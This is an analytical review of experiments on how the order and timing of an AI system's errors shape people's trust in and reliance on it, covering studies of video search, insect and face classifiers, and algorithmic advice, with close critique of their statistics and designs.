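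The experiment measured beliefs about weaknesses poorly. The researchers compared participants' estimates with the system's positive predictive value, which is the share of its matches that were correct. That figure doesn't count anything the system missed, so a participant who rated the system lower because it had overlooked several pineapples could be classed as too pessimistic. Nourani and colleagues also acknowledge that participants probably never noticed many of the omissions, because finding them would have meant searching the longer list of unmatched videos. The researchers suspect that this is why they found no difference between the groups. If so, the strengths-first group may have had a worse picture of the weaknesses than the experiment could reveal.

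The 12 predictions avoid this problem because participants had to say what the system would do, not how good it was. People with explanations got 59.9% right and people without them got 60.1%. That is an average of about 7.2 correct answers out of 12, which across more than 100 people is clearly above the 6 expected from coin tosses. Nourani and colleagues nevertheless describe the scores in their discussion as around 50%, or close to guessing. Participants had learned a little about the system, but neither a good start nor explanations detectably helped them learn more.

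### Did a good start make people rely on the system more?

Nourani and colleagues attribute the strengths-first group's extra errors to automation bias. They argue that people who had seen the tool work well kept accepting its search results when they should have checked them, while people who had seen it fail relied more on themselves. This is a plausible inference from the number of wrong answers, though Ma presents it in his survey as a finding. Participants could also have got a policy wrong by searching for the wrong thing or miscounting the days. To establish over-reliance, the researchers would need to know what the tool had shown each participant before each wrong answer.

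The logs do not clearly support the inference either. If weaknesses-first participants relied more on themselves, they would probably have spent longer watching videos or searched differently, but order had no detectable effect on total time or the number of searches. Participants could still have worked differently, since someone could spend the same 20 minutes watching more videos and deciding faster. The number of videos each person opened would be more informative, but the paper does not report it.

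As further evidence, Nourani and colleagues report that strengths-first participants said they used the explanations more (F(1, 156) = 4.76, partial eta squared = 0.030). However, only 54 people saw explanations, and each gave three ratings. The test would have 156 degrees of freedom if it treated those 162 ratings as coming from 162 different people. Someone who heavily uses one kind of explanation probably uses the others too, so three ratings from one person contain less information than ratings from three people. If the correlation between a person's ratings were above about 0.1, a test that allowed for it would not find a significant effect of order.

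The same problem does not undermine the finding that participants preferred the highlighted segments to the other two kinds of explanation. The same people rated all three kinds, and accounting for the correlation between each person's ratings would normally strengthen the finding. The preference was also much larger, with a partial eta squared of 0.176 for reported use and 0.111 for helpfulness.

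Nourani and colleagues write in their discussion that the strengths-first group found explanations significantly more helpful, but their results section reports only that helpfulness ratings differed between the three kinds of explanation, regardless of order. Even if strengths-first participants did use explanations more, that would not show that they accepted the tool's answers too readily, because people also read explanations to check an answer.

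### Fatigue and other explanations

Strengths-first participants reached the hard policies last. They were students working unsupervised for class credit, and checking the policies took about 20 minutes. If they became tired or bored, they would have checked less carefully when the tool started making mistakes. Weaknesses-first participants may have become equally tired, but by then they were working on policies that the tool usually got right, so carelessness would have caused few errors. Fatigue or boredom would therefore produce more errors in the strengths-first group even if first impressions had no influence.

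Practice could have had the opposite effect. Strengths-first participants had already used the tool on several easier policies before they reached the hard ones, and that practice should have helped them. The experiment cannot separate practice, fatigue and first impressions, because the order of the policies changed all three together.

More detailed results might show whether suspicion or fatigue was responsible. If a bad start made people suspicious, weaknesses-first participants should have kept opening and checking videos even when they reached the easy policies. If fatigue was responsible, both groups should have checked less and less as they went on. A future experiment could also put a break between the sessions, or give everyone the same test policies at the same point after a good or bad start, so that fatigue would be about equal across the groups when the researchers compared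 their errors.

The accuracy estimates are better evidence of a lasting first impression. Weaknesses-first participants had just finished four policies on which the tool performed well, yet they rated it lower on those components than people who had worked on them earlier. A simple recency effect would have made their ratings higher. However, people may pay less attention as a task goes on, as some theories of primacy hold. Participants who encountered carrots only near the end might have watched fewer carrot videos, learned less about how the tool handled them and felt less sure of their estimates. In that case, the order of the policies would have lowered the ratings through declining attention, not through a bad first impression that affected how people saw the later policies.

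Pesenti and colleagues also object that participants chose for themselves what to inspect. The two groups had the same policies and videos but could make different searches, so they may not have seen the same outputs. Any systematic difference between the groups would still come from the order of the policies. But a bad start may have changed which outputs people looked at next, rather than how they judged the same outputs, much as in the hot-stove effect.

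Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022) explain in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* that this freedom was deliberate. An earlier study, in which participants reviewed a fixed set of the model's answers, had not found differences in their mental models. The researchers thought that people needed to explore the system at their own pace to form a mental model. Their later design is closer to how people use a search tool at work, but it tests the effect of order on judgement less precisely.

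### Could explanations have removed part of the effect?

Nourani and colleagues conclude that "explanations alone cannot solve the strong bias created by first impressions". They base this partly on the finding that participants who saw the system's weaknesses first made fewer errors, whether or not they had explanations. But they report one order effect averaged across the groups with and without explanations, and no significant interaction. They do not report a separate test of the order effect in each group.

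With 110 participants in four groups, the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if the interaction's partial eta squared was about 0.068 or more, which is larger than the 0.058 found for the effect of order. Explanations could plausibly have had a benefit so small that the experiment was very unlikely to detect it.

If explanations had removed the order effect completely, only people without explanations would have shown it. The average effect across both groups would then be half the effect in that group. The interaction would be the same size as this average, because it is calculated as half the difference between the two groups. If the true average effect was the 0.058 that the researchers observed, the experiment would have had about a 73% chance of detecting the interaction. It did not detect one, which is some evidence against complete removal, though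 far from proof.

If explanations had cut the order effect in half while the average effect stayed the same, the partial eta squared of the interaction would have been about 0.007, and the experiment would have had about a 14% chance of detecting it. For an 80% chance of detection, the researchers would have needed around 1,150 participants. So explanations may have halved the effect of a first impression on errors, and the experiment would probably have missed it. They may also have done nothing or made the effect worse.

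Pesenti and colleagues later planned for this problem by calculating that they needed at least 330 people, each judging 40 images, to have an 82% chance of detecting a small-to-medium interaction in their own design. The kitchen experiment had a single error score for each person, based on a few yes-or-no answers.

The experiment gives firmer evidence that explanations did not help people predict the system. The groups differed by 0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −5 to +5), so any average benefit was probably less than one extra correct prediction out of 12. This counts against H4, at least for these explanations, but provides little evidence about H3, which concerns whether explanations change the effect of order.

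Nourani and colleagues found an interaction only for confidence in those predictions. Among people without explanations, those who saw strengths first were more confident than those who saw weaknesses first. The paper reports no such gap among people with explanations, seemingly because explanations made weaknesses-first participants more confident (p < 0.01). Explanations may therefore have cancelled the effect of a bad start on confidence, which is the pattern that H3 predicted for reliance. But the participants' predictions were no more accurate with explanations.

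Nourani and colleagues call this increase overconfidence, which is reasonable because nothing in the accuracy scores justified it. It is harder to say whether participants were overconfident in absolute terms, because they could only mark each prediction as low or high confidence, and "high" might mean 60% sure to one person and 95% to another.

Participants given explanations also made fewer searches per policy than the others, with about as many errors. *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* offers the hypothesis that explanations let people reach the same accuracy with less work. That would be a practical benefit even if explanations did nothing about first impressions. However, task time did not detectably fall, so participants may have just replaced time spent searching with time spent reading explanations.

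The experiment tested only local explanations, which each cover a single video, in a tool designed for novices. Nourani and colleagues note that their results may not apply to more technical explanations or to global ones. A global explanation, such as an account of which ingredients the model usually misses, might have helped participants more, but none of them saw one.

### Three publications about one experiment

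The 2020 abstract, the 2021 paper and the 2022 journal article all report this experiment. The abstract and the paper give identical F values for errors, estimates of strengths and reported use of explanations. In the journal article, Nourani and colleagues state that the findings come from the two earlier publications. The article adds a conceptual model of how people's backgrounds and earlier experiences affect their use of AI. The three publications therefore count as one piece of evidence about first impressions.

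The publications also differ on some details. In the 2020 abstract, Nourani and colleagues reported recruiting 120 students, of whom 114 passed the attention check. In the 2021 paper, they reported 116 and 110. The strengths-first groups are the same size in both, but each weaknesses-first group has two fewer people in the 2021 paper. The researchers do not explain the difference in any of the publications. The 106 degrees of freedom reported in 2020 fit 110 participants, not 114, so the error may be in the abstract's description of the sample. The 2022 article reports the test on searches twice, once with 106 degrees of freedom and once with 110, which would fit 114 participants. Explanations significantly reduced the number of searches in both versions of the test.

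More importantly, the 2022 article's conclusion about explanations does not match its results. Nourani and colleagues write that explanations "tempered" the over-reliance of people who saw the system's strengths first and gave them more accurate mental models, but did little for people who saw its weaknesses first. In their results, explanations had no detectable effect on errors or on estimates of the system's accuracy, and the researchers found no sign that the effect of explanations on errors depended on whether people saw strengths or weaknesses first. The one clear change was that explanations made the weaknesses-first group more confident in predictions that were no more accurate.

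## Experiments in which people check an image classifier

Participants in the kitchen-video experiment chose their own searches, but studies of image classifiers can show everyone the same outputs. Researchers have done this with images of insects and faces. The order of a classifier's mistakes had a large effect on how accurate people with entomology training thought it was, but little or no effect on people who checked whether a system had found a face.

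### Trust ratings in the insect study

For each photograph in the insect study, Nourani and colleagues asked participants whether the highlighted patch suited the system's answer and how confident they were that the answer was correct. At the end, participants described in their own words how their trust had changed. Each combination of training and order had 28 participants, except the trained group that saw the errors first, which had 27.

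The table gives F values with 1 and 107 degrees of freedom. All have p < 0.001 unless marked. The last two columns give the gap between the correct-first and errors-first groups in standard deviations, and a positive number means the correct-first group was higher.

| Measure | Training | Order | Interaction | Gap, trained | Gap, novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight trust ratings | 39.07 | 17.66 | 26.14 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
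| Final estimate of accuracy | 76.88 | 14.48 | 13.13 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Final trust questionnaire | 87.84 | 3.75 (p = 0.055) | 2.10 (p = 0.149) | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Nourani and colleagues do not report the gaps, but the gaps can be calculated from the F values if we assume that the four groups are equal in size and that order mattered more to trained participants than to novices.

The largest gap is in average trust, and Nourani and colleagues take it as support for their hypothesis that a good first impression raises experts' trust overall. But this measure is a poor test of primacy, because trust that simply tracked the system's accuracy so far would also have averaged much higher in the correct-first order. The table shows the share of names that had been correct by the time of each rating:

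| Photographs seen | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 76% | 63% | 54% | 47.5% |
| Errors first | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% | 30% | 40% | 47.5% |

Nourani and colleagues also compared each person's first and last ratings. Among trained participants, trust fell a lot in the correct-first order and rose only slightly in the errors-first order. The researchers conclude that experts adjust a good first impression but stay distrustful after a bad one. The running share of correct names changes by similar amounts, falling 52.5 points in the correct-first order and rising 47.5 in the errors-first order, so it doesn't explain why trust fell so much more than it rose.

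There are other explanations, however. Trust need not rise in step with accuracy. An entomologist who thinks any classifier below 90% is useless would lose trust as accuracy fell from 100% to 47.5%, but would have no reason to gain any as it rose from zero to 47.5%. Trust might also drift downwards during a long task whatever the system does, which would exaggerate the fall and hide part of the rise. The experiment could not detect such a drift because it had no group that saw steady accuracy.

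The statistical test does not settle this either. It compares changes with opposite signs, so it would probably show a difference even if trust rose in one order exactly as much as it fell in the other. The paper reports the same F value, 39.02, for the effect of order on these changes and for the interaction. That could be a misprint, but the two values would also nearly match if order made no difference to how novices' trust changed.

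### Better evidence from the final estimates

The final accuracy estimates don't have these problems. Among trained participants, the gap of 1.4 standard deviations has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.0, so chance is unlikely to explain it, even with only 55 people.

The estimates don't show why the first impression lasted. Trained participants in the errors-first group may have recognised the later names as correct but given them too little weight. Or they may have grown so suspicious that they doubted names they would otherwise have accepted, as in Rabin and Schrag's model of confirmatory bias. The confidence ratings for individual photographs could distinguish these explanations. If suspicion was responsible, errors-first participants should have been less confident than correct-first participants about the same correct names. Nourani and colleagues collected 40 of these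 ratings from each person but do not report them.

On the final trust questionnaire, the implied gap among trained participants is about 0.6 standard deviations. A gap of that size would be significant if tested alone (p of about 0.02), but not after the correction that Nourani and colleagues used when comparing all four groups. The effect of order on trained participants' final stated trust is therefore uncertain.

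Participants' accounts suggest that early errors had a lasting influence on some people but not all. In the correct-first group, 21 of the 28 trained participants wrote that their trust had started high and then fallen. In the errors-first group, only 8 of 27 reported a rise. Another 11 expressed strong distrust, and 5 said that their trust had fallen, even though the system improved. One participant noticed the improvement but still distrusted the system because "the misidentifications it made were too scandalous". The correct-first group saw the same misidentifications but gave higher estimates of accuracy.

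The five people whose trust fell may have been accurately describing an early drop. Most people have some expectations of a classifier before they see its first answer, and 21 errors in a row would disappoint almost anyone who could recognise them.

### What expertise changes

In the study by Nourani and colleagues, novices formed an impression of the classifier that was too favourable in both orders. They probably missed many of the errors, so they had little reason to form different impressions in the two orders. The results therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that "only those with domain knowledge form first impressions of the system".

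On this view, expertise matters because it helps people recognize errors. Nourani and colleagues acknowledge that novices might respond as the experts did if they could judge the errors correctly. The kitchen-video experiment supports this. Its participants were students who needed no special training to see whether a cook was holding a carrot, and order affected how many mistakes they made.

The insect study cannot establish that training caused the difference between the groups, because the researchers could assign the order people saw but not their training in entomology. Most of the novices were studying computing, and they may have had more faith in image classifiers or less interest in insects. The trained group included practitioners as well as students. In a stronger test, researchers would recruit only novices and tell half of them, after each photograph, whether the classifier had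 named the insect correctly. If the effect of order depends on people being able to see when the classifier is wrong, order should affect only those who receive this feedback.

The researchers deliberately included some photographs that novices could identify, such as one of a desert tarantula, along with harder ones. Novices' confidence ratings on the easy photographs could also have shown whether they spotted the classifier's errors. If they spotted many of them and order still made no difference, the visibility explanation would look much weaker.

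### Correcting boxes around faces

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) studied people who correct a system's mistakes. They used a task almost anyone can do, checking whether a box on a photograph contains a face. They analysed data from 153 online workers, who each checked three rounds of 30 photographs. A simulated system drew boxes around the faces, but it sometimes missed a face or put a box around something else.

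Of these participants, 78 corrected the mistakes by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. They believed the system would learn from their corrections during a 45-second pause between rounds. The other 75 only marked each result as right or wrong, and nothing suggested that the system would change. Nobody saw any explanation apart from the boxes, which were the system's answers.

The researchers also varied when the errors appeared. The classifier's accuracy rose from 70% to 80% to 90% for some participants, fell from 90% to 80% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. Everyone saw 18 errors and rated their trust only at the end, so comparing the groups' ratings is a fair test of whether the order of errors affects trust.

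Participants who made corrections trusted the system less than those who did not (F(1, 147) = 7.61, effect size 0.049). They also gave lower estimates of its accuracy (F(1, 147) = 6.99, effect size 0.035). The effect was negative whether accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same, although Honeycutt and colleagues had expected corrections to increase trust when the system then improved. They suggest that people remember an error better when they have spent effort fixing it.

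The order of the errors had no detectable effect on final trust, although participants apparently noticed whether the system was getting better or worse. When asked how it had changed, people in the rising group answered more positively than people in the falling group, by almost two standard deviations.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The difference in first impressions was mild, since the classifier made nine errors in the first 30 photographs for the rising group and three for the falling group. The experiment also had only about 51 people in each accuracy group, so a gap in trust between the rising and falling groups had to be around 0.55 standard deviations or more for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

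The supposed updates make the result for participants who made corrections harder to interpret. If they believed the system was learning, they had good reason to judge it mainly by the last round. Unbiased participants would then have put more trust in a system that had reached 90% than in one that had fallen to 70%. Participants may have shown no difference because they put little weight on the latest round, or because a lasting first impression cancelled out a justified preference for recent evidence.

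### Opinions that drift when accuracy does not

In the 2020 experiment, the people who made corrections were also the only ones who believed the system was learning. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated the effect of making corrections from that of expecting updates. It added people who made corrections without expecting updates and people who expected updates without making corrections. The system's accuracy stayed at 80% throughout. The analysis covered 107 people, some of them from the earlier study.

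Believing in updates had no detectable effect on trust or estimates of accuracy. According to the abstract, corrections lowered trust, but the effect in the results section is not significant. This doesn't overturn the 2020 finding, because a sample of 107 gave only about a 64% chance of detecting an effect as large as the earlier one. The study also isn't an independent replication, since it reuses part of the earlier data.

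People's opinions changed even though the system did not, which is a more important result for research on first impressions. Participants' estimates of accuracy fell over the three rounds, although it was always 80% (F(2, 206) = 11.88). In two further experiments, 144 online workers and 94 students checked a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. This program was also always 80% accurate, but these participants thought it was improving (F(2, 274) = 99.33 for the workers and F(2, 182) = 14.19 for the students).

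The researchers varied the order of the three blocks of passages for the students, so that each block appeared equally often in each round. The students' estimates still rose, so an unusually easy final block cannot explain the whole effect. Their estimates rose less than those of the workers, who all saw the passages in the same order. That fixed order may have contributed to the workers' larger rise, although the two groups also differed in other ways.

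Honeycutt and colleagues think people became harsher about the face boxes because the errors were clear-cut, and more lenient about the passages because they could adjust their own ideas to the system's reasoning. Participants who checked passages saw the five words that had contributed most to each decision, and which words matter most is partly a matter of opinion. But the researchers did not vary how subjective the task was within a single experiment. The tasks also differed in material, length and whether participants saw explanations.

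Whatever its cause, this drift makes changes in trust over time hard to interpret without a group for whom the classifier's accuracy stays steady. A downward drift like the one for faces could have produced part of the lopsided change among trained participants in the insect study. The drift matters less when comparing final opinions, because by then people in both orders have worked through the same number of images.

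### A larger test with blurred faces

Pesenti and colleagues adapted the face task for two larger experiments. They were interested in explanatory interactive learning, in which people correct a model's explanations and the model learns from the corrections. If the order of the images distorts those corrections, the model will learn from distorted data. They also thought the errors in the 2020 task might have been too obvious for an order effect to appear, so they blurred the images heavily.

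Every image contained one face and one box. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. Some incorrect boxes missed the face completely, and others overlapped it by a quarter. Pesenti and colleagues call the boxes explanations because they show which part of the image led the model to detect a face. However, the instructions in the preprint's appendix told participants that the model's job was to locate the face, so for them the box was the model's answer.

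In the first experiment, 359 participants each checked 40 images. The model was 60% accurate overall, but its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for the third. The main behavioural measure was agreement, the share of the model's box that the participant's final box covered. A score of 1 means the participant left the box where it was.

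Order affected agreement mainly on the difficult images with incorrect boxes (three-way interaction F(2, 12862) = 7.99, p < 0.001). On these images, average agreement was 0.19 in the rising group and 0.24 in both the steady and falling groups. Pesenti and colleagues interpret this as a small primacy effect, in which people who saw many errors early relied less on the model when they were unsure. The effect came mostly from boxes that were partly on the face.

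The difference of 0.05 is larger than it looks. Half of these incorrect boxes overlapped the face by a quarter, so a participant who placed every box perfectly would still score 0.125. The rising group scored about 0.065 above that minimum, and the other groups about 0.115 above it. The gap is also around half a standard deviation, assuming that the paper's ± figures are standard deviations across participants. Even the higher score is close to the minimum, though, so people rarely left a badly placed box where it was.

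It is less clear that the difference is a primacy effect. In the rising group, six of the eight difficult images with incorrect boxes appeared in the first half, when the model had been right only about 40% of the time. In the falling group, six of the eight appeared in the second half, after the model had been right 80% of the time. When one of these images appeared, the model's accuracy so far was typically about 43% in the rising group, 60% in the steady group and 71% in the falling group. Even unbiased participants would therefore have relied on the model less in the rising group. Average trust in the insect study has the same problem.

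Running accuracy does not fully explain the results either, because it should have led the falling group to agree more than the steady group, and the two groups agreed equally often. Practice probably isn't the explanation, since it should have helped the falling group correct the boxes they saw late. To isolate a lasting impression, the researchers would need to compare how people handled the same images at the end of the session, when everyone had seen the same number of errors.

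Order had little effect on how well people placed the boxes. Their final boxes covered about three-quarters of the face on average in all three groups. The falling group did slightly better on incorrect boxes than the steady group, but Pesenti and colleagues say this may be noise.

Final ratings of the model were almost identical across the three groups (p = 0.909). On a scale from 1 to 7, they were 3.06 in the rising group, 3.11 in the steady group and 3.13 in the falling group. This null result is much more informative than the one from the 2020 face study. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the rising and falling groups runs from about −0.3 to +0.2 points, so the experiment rules out all but a small effect on this scale.

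The scale is a rather mixed measure of trust. It averages four statements, including one about whether the model's outputs are predictable and one about whether it would outperform a novice human. Someone could find a model predictable because it keeps making the same mistake. Participants did not estimate the model's accuracy as a percentage. In the insect study, order affected that estimate more clearly than any other final measure.

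### Whether an impression survives an update

In their second experiment, Pesenti and colleagues tested whether experience with one version of a model affects how people treat the next. They had 354 people each check 40 images classified by a model that was 40%, 60% or 80% accurate. Participants then waited five seconds while the model supposedly learned from users' feedback. The next 40 images were the same for everyone, and the model was 60% accurate on them.

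This tests carry-over and not order alone, because the groups saw different evidence. Across both sessions, the model was right 50% of the time for people who started with the worst version and 70% for people who started with the best. An unbiased participant who ignored the update would therefore have finished with a higher opinion of the model if they had started with the best version.

The researchers found no such difference. Agreement in the second session averaged 0.63, 0.62 and 0.61 in the groups that had started at 40%, 60% and 80%. The corresponding final ratings were 3.38, 3.43 and 3.34 (p = 0.821). People who had started with the worst version were one or two percentage points less accurate on incorrect boxes than the other groups. The researchers suggest that these people may have relied more on the model after noticing an improvement, but warn that this difference, too, could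 be noise.

Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed. The experiment could not test this explanation because it had no group that saw the same change in accuracy without hearing about an update. Seeing 40 new images may have been enough to replace the old impression, even without the announcement. Or participants may have judged each box by looking at the image, so their opinion of the model hardly mattered.

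It is also unclear whether the first session created different impressions. To check, the researchers compared agreement in that session and found averages of 0.42, 0.57 and 0.70, but people agree more with a model that is right more often, whatever they think of it. Participants with no opinion of the model who placed every box perfectly would have scored about 0.51, 0.68 and 0.84. The trust ratings from the end of the first session would be a better check. Pesenti and colleagues collected them but report only one comparison of ratings, which apparently uses those from the end of the experiment. If the groups' ratings were already equal after the first session, there was no difference in trust to carry over.

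### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't show why order affected trained entomologists much more than people checking faces.

| | Insects, trained | Insects, novices | Clear faces | Blurred faces, one session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 55 | 56 | 153 | 359 |
| Accuracy in the best and worst stretches | 95%, 0% | 95%, 0% | 90%, 70% | 80%, 40% |
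| Could people see the errors? | Usually | Often not | Yes | Yes, but less easily |
| Could people correct them? | No | No | 78 could | Yes |
| Order effect on final estimate of overall accuracy | Large | None found | Not measured | Not measured |
| Order effect on final trust ratings | Uncertain | None found | None found | None found |

One difference between the insect study and the face experiments is how extreme the first impressions were. If a classifier is right 47.5% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of it starting with 21 errors in a row, as in the insect study, is about one in 750,000. The starts in the face experiments were far more likely. With a 60% accurate model, about one user in 18 would see eight or fewer correct outputs in the first 20, as people in Pesenti and colleagues' rising group did. With an 80% accurate system, about one user in eight would see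 nine or more errors in the first 30, as in the rising group of the 2020 study. The insect study may therefore show what happens after an exceptionally bad start. In practice, though, errors often cluster, and a user whose first task is one the system handles badly could have a similar experience.

The choice of measure also matters. The only large effect of order on a final judgement was on estimated accuracy, which neither face study measured for the system as a whole. Results for final trust ratings are more consistent, since none of the studies found a significant effect of order. But the gap implied for trained entomologists, about 0.6 standard deviations, is larger than any gap compatible with the ratings in the blurred-face experiment, so the two studies probably differ in more than their choice of measure.

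Sample size is not a good explanation for the large effect in the insect study. Small experiments can exaggerate effects, but even the lower end of the confidence interval for the effect on accuracy estimates is large by the usual standards. Sample size matters more for the clear-face experiment, which could easily have missed a modest effect on trust.

People in the face studies could correct errors, while people in the insect study could only rate them. Correcting an output forces someone to examine it, which might prevent the loss of attention that causes primacy according to some theories. However, participants in the insect study had to rate every name and explanation, and the trained ones still showed a strong order effect. In a single experiment, Honeycutt and colleagues let only some participants correct errors, and order had no detectable effect on trust whether or not people could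 make corrections. But there were about 25 people in each combination of correction and accuracy, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference.

How easily people could spot errors fits the pattern of results best. As theories of confirmatory bias predict, the order of errors mattered most to trained entomologists, who could recognise many errors but still found some identifications difficult. Order made no detectable difference to novices, who often could not spot wrong names, or to people checking clear faces, where errors were obvious. In the blurred-face experiment, the effect on agreement appeared mainly in difficult images with boxes that were only partly wrong. But running accuracy could also explain that last result, and none of these studies varied the visibility of errors while keeping the people, the task and the sequence of errors the same.

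## Experiments in which people take or refuse an algorithm's advice

People often can't tell whether advice is right, because they tend to want it when they don't know the answer. Their opinion of the adviser could therefore matter more than when they are checking something they can usually judge by eye, such as a box around a face. To study first impressions, researchers have given people a run of mostly good advice or correct outputs, with an error near the start or near the end. In some experiments, early errors did more than late ones to stop people following the advice, while in others people rated their trust lower after late errors. These results conflict less than they seem to, because people who rate their trust at the end of a session have just seen a late error but saw an early one long before.

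### How to measure the use of advice

In many advice experiments, participants answer a question themselves, see the algorithm's answer, and then answer again. For numerical answers, researchers often calculate the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

In *When the AI is wrong*, Mesters used weight on advice to measure how far people moved toward an AI's recommendation when they estimated what percentage of an image's pixels were orange. If someone first says 30%, the AI recommends 50%, and they settle on 45%, their weight on advice is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it.

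The measure has two weaknesses. It becomes erratic when the first answer is close to the advice. For example, someone who moves from 49% to 52% after a recommendation of 50% gets a weight of 3. Also, as with any count of agreement, a high weight could reflect either good judgement or compliance.

In advice tasks, people often learn that an algorithm was wrong only if someone tells them the right answer. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports how trust changed when people making predictions received such feedback. Trust rose over time as people saw the AI perform well, but it fell in the next task after one where trusting the AI had made their prediction worse. People whose trust fell also tended to predict less accurately in that next task. These analyses were exploratory, but they show why a drop in reliance can be harmful. If the AI is better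 than the person on average, giving up on it after one bad answer, which researchers call algorithm aversion, means losing good advice.

### What an unbiased user would do after one error

Users can react more strongly to early errors without being biased. Suppose an algorithm gives advice on 14 cases and is wrong once. An error on the second case lowers the estimate of the algorithm's accuracy from 67% to 50%, according to the formula for the unbiased user. An error on the 13th case lowers it from 93% to 87%. The early error has almost three times the effect, but the final estimate is 87.5% in either case.

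To show that a first impression lasted, researchers need to find that an early error still affects people more than a later one after both groups have seen the same number of good and bad answers.

### An early error with lasting effects

In two experiments for *When Algorithms Err* (2023), Kim, Yang and Zhang examined how much people relied on a predictive algorithm after it made a substantial error. The error came either when people had just started using the algorithm or after they had used it for an extended period. Early errors reduced reliance substantially and persistently, while late errors reduced it less and only temporarily.

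An unbiased user's reliance would also drop less after a late error than after an early one. The difference in how long the drops lasted is more interesting. After 14 cases, an unbiased user who has seen one error should rate the algorithm about 6 percentage points lower than someone who has seen none, regardless of when the error occurred. If an early error still reduces reliance at that point and a late one does not, users are giving early evidence too much weight. The finding therefore looks like a primacy effect, as long as it holds when both groups have seen the same number of predictions.

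Kim and colleagues also found that timing no longer had a significant effect when users had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions. One possible reason is that people who can only accept or reject a prediction may respond to a bad error by rejecting everything, whereas people who can move part of the way towards a prediction can give the algorithm slightly less weight and raise that weight again later. Control might also keep people looking at the algorithm's answers, which would guard against the hot-stove effect.

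The result alone doesn't prove that control removes the effect of timing, because that would require a significant interaction between the two. Still, it suggests that how people use an algorithm could determine whether a bad start has lasting effects. Despite its title, Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* is a short summary of Kim's research on error timing. It says that people who can adjust how much they depend on an AI also report being more satisfied and more willing to rely on it. That would make control useful even if it didn't change the effect of first impressions.

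### Trust and reliance after the same error

In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) measured both stated trust and reliance. They had 208 people evaluate 14 legal cases, judging each one before and after receiving an algorithm's advice. The AI performed well overall but made an occasional error, either early or late.

| | After an early error | After a late error |
|---|---|---|
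| Self-reported trust | Fell significantly, then recovered quickly | Fell significantly, then recovered quickly |
| Reliance | Fell significantly, then recovered | No significant fall |

Kahr and colleagues conclude that late errors damage trust less than early ones, and that trust recovers from them faster. They suggest that people build up trust while a system performs well, which makes them more tolerant of its later errors.

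The reliance results are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a significant fall after early errors and a non-significant fall after late errors could be almost the same size. Researchers have to compare the two falls directly to show that timing matters. The direction of the difference agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding, though, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The proposed explanation also fits reliance better than it fits trust. If built-up trust protected people against a late error, the protection should show in their trust ratings, but those fell significantly too. Habit could also explain the pattern. By the later cases, a participant may have settled into moving, say, halfway towards the advice each time, and may keep doing so while reporting less trust. *It seems smart but it acts stupid* (2023), an earlier paper from Kahr's research, hints at this.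 In its experiment, people estimated jail time for 20 criminal cases with AI advice. When the model was accurate, stated trust rose over time while the behavioural measure of trust merely did not decline, so people can apparently come to think better of an adviser without following it more.

People react less to late errors than to early ones. This does not fit well with the adding version of Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, which predicts that an error lowers trust most when trust is already high. A model in which new evidence changes people's trust less as evidence accumulates fits better. Such a model can describe an unbiased user as well as one with a lasting first impression.

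Kahr and colleagues differ from Kim and colleagues mainly on whether trust recovers after an early error. In the legal task, an early error caused a temporary setback but had no lasting effect on trust or reliance, as one would expect if people kept learning from the advice.

### When late errors lower trust more

Mesters expected an early error to reduce trust and reliance more than a late one. The 197 participants worked in a simulated chemical plant, where orange pixels represented a reactive substance in containers. They gave an estimate, waited while the AI assistant supposedly analysed the sample, saw its recommendation and gave a final estimate. The recommendation was faulty in 10% of trials, and participants were randomly assigned to see these errors early or late.

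Contrary to the prediction, people rated the AI as significantly more trustworthy when the error came early. The timing of the error had no significant effect on how much weight they gave the AI's advice. Mesters suggests that many participants may not have noticed the errors, but enough must have noticed for timing to affect the ratings. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect on behaviour. With 197 people in two roughly equal groups, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations.

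A larger experiment varied both the severity and the timing of the error. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 online participants to imagine being either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children from harmful images. Participants judged a simulated classifier but did not decide whether to follow its advice, so the experiment measured trust but not reliance.

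Each participant saw the classifier's answers for 14 images. A control group saw no errors, and the others saw one wrong answer at the start, at the end or at a random point in between. Every error was a false alarm, in which the classifier flagged something harmless as dangerous. In a preliminary study, 117 people had rated how severe the false alarms were. Two contexts, two levels of severity and four error schedules made 16 groups of about 23 people each. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after the last image.

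Severity (F(1, 348) = 4.28) and timing (F(3, 348) = 6.90) both had significant effects on trust, and the two interacted (F(3, 348) = 4.34). Freel and colleagues report a partial eta squared of 0.04 for all three effects, but the F values imply about 0.01 for severity, 0.06 for timing and 0.04 for the interaction, so severity had a smaller effect on average than the paper reports.

Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last. When a mild error came last, trust was 3.35, slightly above the average of 3.27 across all the mild-error groups, so being last did not make a mild error harmful. Freel and colleagues conclude that late, severe errors damage trust most, especially in the military setting, and attribute this to recency bias.

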